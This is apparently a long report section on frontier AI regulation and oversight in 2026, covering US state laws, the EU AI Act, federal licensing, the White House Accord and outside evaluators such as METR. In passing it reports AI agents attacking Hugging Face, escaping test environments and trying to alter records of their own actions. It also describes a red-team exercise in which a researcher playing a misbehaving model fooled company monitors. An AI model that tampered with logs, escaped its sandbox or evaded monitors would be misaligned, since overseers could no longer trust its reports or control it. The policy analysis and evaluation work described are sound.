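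Employees can also warn outsiders, which takes fewer people than a mass resignation. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what could make an AI system dangerous is legal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has protected some employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to file a report. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify.

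Anthropic's stock market listing gave its employees some added protection. Federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud against shareholders, so an Anthropic employee who thinks the company has misled investors about a model's dangers now has another legal route for reporting it. In February 2026, Anthropic also expanded its own reporting channels and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might violate its safety policy. Asking a question is easier than making an accusation, but reports and questions sent through these channels still go to the company itself.

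Some contracts have discouraged people from speaking at all. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' shares, including those they had already earned, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise.

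The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees who see a former colleague face legal action for criticising the company have good reason to keep quiet, despite the written policy.

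## What does the law now require of frontier developers?

American law mostly requires frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, but Congress has not. None of the state laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks and allowing officials to take a model off the market.

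The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; the Senate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315); and the EU's AI Act. The EU column includes the Act's code of practice, a detailed compliance guide that companies can choose to sign.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
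|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
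| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of safety documents, where these help to reduce risk (code) |
| What they must report to officials | Critical incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Incidents within 72 hours, and the same summaries | Incidents within 72 hours, and the same summaries | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, the full framework and a report on each model (code) |
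| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | The state emergency agency, the attorney general and a yearly independent auditor | The European Commission, which can test models itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
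| Whose safety standard | The company's | The company's | The company's | The law requires risk reduction. The company proposes an acceptable level, and the Commission can disagree |

### Company rules with the force of law

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company might get around its overseers. The company must describe its approach to each, but the law doesn't prescribe one. The attorney general can sue a company that promises in its framework to delay a model and then releases it anyway, but has little to enforce if the company promised only to consider a delay.

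*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that a company could discover a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is slightly too strong, because the law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk, and one with no safeguards probably wouldn't comply. But the law doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

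A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could drop a threshold, release a model that exceeds it the next day, and publish its justification weeks later. xAI removed its cyberattack thresholds in 2025 after a model had exceeded them. SB 53 would probably have allowed this if the company had given a reason.

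Regardless of their frameworks, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule could be more useful than the duty to publish because it also applies to what a company tells journalists and customers.

Earlier bills were stricter. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models, pay for yearly audits and be able to shut the models down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that the bill also carried larger penalties. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that legislators then weakened SB 53 as well after lobbying by the technology industry.

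New York nearly set its own standard. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law, signed in March 2026, closely follows California's (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final deal left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

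Hochul's objection has some force, since there is no agreed way to measure an unreasonable risk from AI. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure, which it argues leaves room for experiment while the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) calls the problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

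The evidence will come slowly, though. California's emergency office must publish anonymous, aggregated summaries of incidents each year from January 2027, New York's office from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029. SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years, so a court could presumably order them to produce it.

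New York and Illinois improve on this a little. New York's new office can write rules requiring more reporting. Illinois requires an outside auditor to check every year whether a large developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass.

New York and Illinois also prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous.

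### What counts as an incident

The three states use the same four-part definition of a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
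- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would therefore not require the developer to report it until someone got hurt. The EU's code requires signatories to report such a theft within five days. Anthropic has proposed a 15-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, according to Pielemeier and colleagues.

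The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to classify. It injured nobody, so only the last part of the definition could apply. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe. Ziosi and her co-authors recommend that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

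A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped much in that case, because the time limit for reporting starts only when a developer learns of an incident. Once OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible, it said so well within even New York's 72-hour limit.

The laws also leave out one of the main dangers, the use of AI to gain extreme power. Their definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a company that uses AI this way. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a fully automated army would be outside their scope if the government had lawfully ordered it.

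### How much a violation costs

Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. The table shows how long it would take Anthropic to earn the amount of each maximum penalty at that rate.

| Penalty | Amount | Anthropic's earning time |
|---|---|---|
| New York or Illinois, each day without a disclosure statement | $1,000 | Half a second |
| California, any violation, or New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
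| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| European Union, 3% of a year's turnover at this rate | About $2 billion | 11 days |

If breaking its framework let Anthropic launch a model a week early and raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $13 million, or 13 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. The attorney general could allege several violations, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them.

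The European figure also needs correcting, because the AI Act bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which lags behind the current size of a fast-growing company. Anthropic has grown about twelvefold in a year. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2025, 3% of a year's turnover would have been about $170 million, which it now earns in less than a day.

A lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine, especially now that Anthropic is a listed company. It could make internal documents public and alarm customers. Smaller developers have less to fear because, although all three states require every developer of a frontier model to report critical incidents, the penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

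### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers owe these duties to the public regardless of what they have promised. The Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the code of practice provides a procedure for setting one. A signatory defines in advance which risks it would accept, explains its reasons to the Commission, and goes ahead with a model only if the risks meet that definition.

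Companies therefore still write the first draft of the standard, but a public body can reject it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act and must show in some other way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web explained that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission may soon make its first big use of these powers. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report of 4 December, says it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

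The case could depend on whether the Act covers a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that testing before release falls under an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it also requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", and that requirement would mean little if everything before release were exempt. If the companies win, Europe's strongest powers will apply only from release, although the most serious failures of 2026 happened before then.

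### Washington's unofficial licence

The federal government has no frontier safety law to enforce, but it still stopped two models in 2026. In June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

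On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. These controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and they can treat giving it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

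Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. The description fits because the government sees a model before the public does, and any company that ignores a request knows that officials can shut down its product. Companies will therefore want permission even if no law requires them to ask for it.

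Under an ordinary licensing system, companies would at least know what they have to prove, how long a decision takes and where they can appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. Outsiders can't tell whether officials judged Anthropic's models on their danger or on something else. The doubt matters because Anthropic's chief executive is unpopular with Trump's supporters. Basu (2026) calls him a "MAGA bogeyman" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

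The episode still shows that a government can act within days when it wants to. It also weakens the claim that only companies can stop a dangerous model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

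1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

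The accord creates no regulator, no penalty and no duty to publish any of these reports. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

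The plan is sensible on paper, and banks use something similar. Its value depends on how independent the top layer is. OpenAI already has a safety committee with the power to halt a release, but a committee at Meta or xAI would answer to a founder who can replace the directors. An internal team can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

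State law could unintentionally give the accord some force. If a company copies the four layers into its published framework, California can fine it for not carrying them out. Falsely telling the public that an independent auditor has approved its controls would probably count as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. A company that signed the accord but did neither of these things would not face these problems.

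### How a licence would work

Under a formal licensing system, a developer would apply for a licence before releasing a model, or even before training it. An agency, or evaluators it had approved, would test the model and review the company's evidence. The agency could grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as limiting access to vetted users, and could suspend the licence if new dangers appeared. In 2023, Microsoft proposed licensing the data centres used in training as well as the finished models. Licensing training could address accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which a check before release would miss.

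The most important choice is who must prove what. Suppose that, after testing, experts think there is a 10% chance that a model is unacceptably dangerous. If the developer must show with 99% confidence that the model is safe, it cannot release the model, but it can if the government must show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Anthropic has found that its tests for biological weapons often leave it with this kind of doubt, so the burden of proof would decide many real cases.

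| System | What could stop a release | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Only the company's own framework | The attorney general, after a violation |
| EU AI Act | An order from the Commission | The Commission, though the company must supply evidence |
| Google's proposal | A missing self-certification | The developer, to itself |
| Anthropic's public proposal, June 2026 | A government decision after outside testing | The government, using the test results |
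| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October 2026 | A court order | The government, which must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| A licence, as Microsoft proposed | A refusal by the regulator | The developer |

A licence puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which has the best access to the evidence and can pay for more tests. Aircraft and medicines are usually regulated this way. But licensing also delays safe models, and with current methods a developer might be unable to prove that any frontier model is safe. A strict licensing law could then become a ban that nobody had voted for. A loose law would return to relying on the company's own judgement, with official approval added.

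China already requires approval before release, but it mostly tests for harmful content. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The government's technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it isn't supposed to answer. The government's AI safety guidance of September 2025 also covers weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding, and the approval rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Critics of American law want the state to set the standard, as it does in China, but the Chinese state doesn't test for most of the catastrophes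 those critics worry about.

The Chinese example also illustrates why some people fear licensing, since people in office can use the power to block models for their own ends. Amodei proposes a blocking power with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would let either a government agency or approved private organisations do the testing. He also expects that the most powerful systems may one day need stricter controls, more like those on nuclear material than those on aircraft.

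### Bills that could change this

Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher bar for government action than the company's public proposal did. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to go to court and show an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Requiring a judge's approval offers some protection against political abuse, but the "imminent" standard fits poorly with a model whose danger depends on who misuses it and when.

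California is moving faster than Congress. On 18 September, Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The state has also passed laws on the credentials and registration of AI auditors, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

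Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53 and has the support of the Assembly's speaker. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that it would bring that law closer to "what it should have been in the first place". SB 27, which is more radical, would limit the share of computing power that the biggest developers can spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

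SB 27's limits would start on 1 April 2027. California laws normally take effect the following January, and Moses points out that a faster start usually requires a two-thirds vote or some special route, such as the budget. The date reflects how urgent the bill's supporters think the problem is, but it is also one of the bill's main obstacles.

### Do the rules protect the companies that help to write them?

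A company that asks for regulation may be hoping to burden its competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry distorts the rules meant to restrain it. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raises this suspicion about the big American developers, which are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

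This objection would apply most strongly to licensing. Suppose a licence cost $50 million in tests, lawyers and security. Anthropic brings in that much revenue in under seven hours, but a start-up with $100 million in yearly revenue would need six months. Open-weight developers might not be able to get a licence at all if the regulator insisted on being able to recall a model.

The existing state laws are a poor example of this kind of capture. They exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties and from the fines. The industry was also divided over them, and lobbyists for large technology companies supported SB 53 less than would be expected if it favored those companies. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups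 as seeking amendments.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and there is better evidence for that. California and New York both removed stricter provisions before their laws took effect, in California's case after industry lobbying. Anthropic's leaked bill would have made it hard for the government to use a power that Anthropic's chief executive had publicly asked for four months earlier.

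With so few experts, industry influence is hard to avoid. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the report that Newsom commissioned before SB 53, later contributed to *Trust but Verify*, and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the Carnegie report's advisers, has moved to OpenAI, and one of that report's writers went to the California office that receives incident reports. None of this shows that anyone gave biased advice, but a regulator that depends on people who may soon want jobs at the companies it regulates probably needs higher salaries and a waiting period between jobs.

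Companies know the most about the models, so excluding them from the drafting wouldn't solve the problem either. A legislature can hear their evidence in public, have other experts check it, and look closely at any clause that costs a company's rivals more than the company itself.

### Can Congress override the states?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53's own terms say it doesn't apply where that happens. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order can't repeal those laws by itself. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the order "outrageous" (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*).

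The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that has not yet been formally introduced, would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws on the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the bill could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

The three state laws share the same thresholds and most of their definitions, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours will meet the deadline in all of them. They also make room for federal rules. Illinois, for example, will accept compliance with federal requirements at least as strict as its own, including on audits (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). So one argument for pre-emption, that developers shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules, is weak for now. Supporters of pre-emption also argue that states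 lack the secret intelligence needed to judge some threats. This argument is stronger, but it supports federal testing more than it supports banning state laws.

The companies also disagree about federal pre-emption of state laws. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI favours "reverse federalism", in which state laws serve as a bridge to a national standard and the federal government handles national security. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless a federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. However, its leaked bill would have overridden some state laws. The company later called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

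A national law as strong as the best state law would be simpler for everyone. But Congress might block the states first and then fail to agree on anything better. Three years is a long wait in this field. At the end of 2023, the most capable model anyone could use was a version of GPT-4.

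## Can outside evaluators, auditors and insurers replace trust in companies?

A law requiring a company to follow its own safety framework works only if someone outside the company can check whether it does. Evaluators and auditors could do the checking, and courts and insurers could make carelessness expensive. In 2026 evaluators had much more access to frontier developers than before, but nearly always at the developers' invitation.

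### Testing, auditing and investigating

Testers measure what a model can do and how it behaves. They need to run the model many times, ideally with some of its safeguards switched off. METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the UK government's AI Security Institute do this work.

An auditor checks whether a company does what it promised, such as whether its misuse filters cover every product. This requires internal documents, logs and staff interviews as well as access to the model. People have often confused auditing with evaluating models, and METR had to explain in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it hadn't meant to claim it had audited anything. Its recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to auditing. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

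On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations into what goes wrong in such incidents and why. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether the agents deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

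To answer these questions, investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts. At OpenAI, investigators couldn't run the prototype that led the attack because the company had already deactivated it.

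| Job | Access needed | Who does it now | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Many runs, some without safeguards | Nonprofits, commercial testers and government institutes | Donors, taxpayers or the developer |
| Auditing a company | Internal documents, logs and staff | METR in part, and the consultancy Accenture under a new deal with Anthropic | METR's donors, and Anthropic for Accenture |
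| Investigating an incident | The models involved, transcripts and training data | The developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | The developer, and the outsiders' donors |

A good test result can't replace an audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs the model. Testers who get only the finished model can't see those procedures.

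### What an embedded evaluator gets

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI developer. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of them and called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. He wants evaluators to report incidents, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and assess both its models and how it trains them.

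A month later, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. The six work under an enforceable contract and cannot share what they learn with the rest of METR.

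Anthropic withholds from outside evaluators customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture (their internal design). It argues that a leak of the architecture would be damaging because evaluators also work with its rivals, and that the architecture seldom matters for assessing risk. It can approve exceptions.

A model's architecture can matter a great deal, though. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists architecture among the evidence that monitoring would probably work on the models of early 2026. Those models' design kept them from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, where a monitor could read them. If Anthropic changed that design, evaluators would need to know at once.

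Anthropic offers evaluators three levels of access, and so far only METR has the highest.

| Level of access | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow study | Whatever Anthropic selects for the question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Wider access | More than for a narrow study | Anything, except material that Anthropic removes under agreed categories |
| Embedded team (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | The same as with wider access |

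Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it decides what falls into them. METR can then say publicly how much access it had and whether it thinks the removal was justified, which would tell readers that something was removed but not what it was.

No law requires Anthropic to keep the team, so it can presumably end the arrangement after giving any notice the contract requires. The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR therefore can't be a meaningful check, because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. That is true of METR's formal power, but expelling evaluators who had just found a problem would embarrass a listed company that advertises their presence, so METR still has some influence.

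### What outsiders have found

Outsiders had already learned important things from shorter visits before Anthropic embedded the team. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. No company could have reached that conclusion about its rivals, because they wouldn't have shown each other the evidence.

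One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the equivalent of an AI model's written reasoning. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

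Outside reviewers can also find that a company reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument behind Anthropic's "low" rating for August. According to 春夏冬, they agreed with the rating, but thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably detect a high risk. This finding is much less reassuring than the rating, because the models are becoming more capable.

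Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, but did neither. It was less open about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version of its August report, it put the acceleration below its threshold of a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the public couldn't see how unsure it was.

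### Who can afford to criticise a developer?

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, though it does use a lot of free computing from AI companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing one developer's goodwill wouldn't bankrupt it.

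METR fails the operational part, as any evaluator would at present, because it can't assess a company's internal work without the company's permission. A developer can also limit the scope of an assessment it has allowed. In METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed this and acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

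Personal ties are harder to avoid. During the same study, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team. The person declined, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. She also reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

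AI companies and safety officials answer that the field is small and that former employees of frontier labs are well suited to judge models. People who have trained these systems do know where to look for problems, and there are very few of them. METR's study of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks but used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work, and about fifteen interviews. A permanent ban on moving between developers and evaluators would make the shortage worse. A waiting period between such jobs, and a rule against negotiating for a job during an assessment, would lose less expertise.

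Each new evaluator also gives thieves another target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but calls both incidents near misses. A small team working on the developer's own computers is probably safer than several organisations that each hold copies of the developer's secrets.

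### Banks, accountants and aircraft

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. American regulators permanently station examiners at the largest banks, and a bank can't refuse them its records or make them leave. The regulators can also fine the bank or order it to change its practices. METR can't fine AI companies or order them to change, though it can publish its findings, which bank examiners usually can't.

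Legal powers help only if supervisors use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had seen many of the problems but hadn't pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. An embedded evaluator could likewise find a dangerous flaw that the company then doesn't fix, so a good arrangement needs a deadline for repairs, after which someone with more power gets involved.

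Financial auditing shows what can happen when a company pays the people who check it. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and both firms collapsed soon after. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also required independent directors, rather than executives, to choose the auditor, and made an auditor's staff wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at a client.

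These reforms left companies paying their own auditors, and serious failures still happen. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion of its supposed cash turned out in 2020 not to exist. Auditors can at least confirm cash with a bank, but an AI auditor would have no outside party who could confirm that a model had no hidden aims.

Aviation regulation relies even more on the manufacturer's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, since it can't hire enough engineers to check everything. Boeing didn't fully inform the agency about changes to the flight-control software of its 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA more control over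 which employees do the delegated work, and banned companies from interfering with those employees. A licence for AI models could fail in the same way if the regulator relied on evidence that only the developer understood.

In the United States, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates plane crashes. It can demand evidence, and because it doesn't regulate aircraft, it has no past approvals to defend and can criticise the regulator, the FAA, as freely as it criticises Boeing. METR's proposal would create something similar for AI if a law backed it. For now, outside investigators can examine an incident only if the company whose model misbehaved invites them.

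### Better ways to choose and pay the checkers

Governments could license private organisations to check AI companies and withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly. The California bill SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have set up such a system and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Verifiers can hire specialists faster than a government can. But if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

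Outside verification also requires specific claims and a way to test them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Auditors can still check simpler facts, such as whether a filter was running on a given day. A routine audit might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

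The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is trying to develop such standards but doesn't audit companies itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage co-wrote, proposes four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can prove. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and access and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and could detect deliberate deception. Rival countries would need that level of assurance before they relied on an audit's result. METR's team at Anthropic would probably fall somewhere in the middle.

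Public testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute don't depend on money from the developers they evaluate. The institute's staff can also work with intelligence agencies on threats that a nonprofit may never hear about. But it tests unreleased models only with the developers' cooperation, and it can't block a release.

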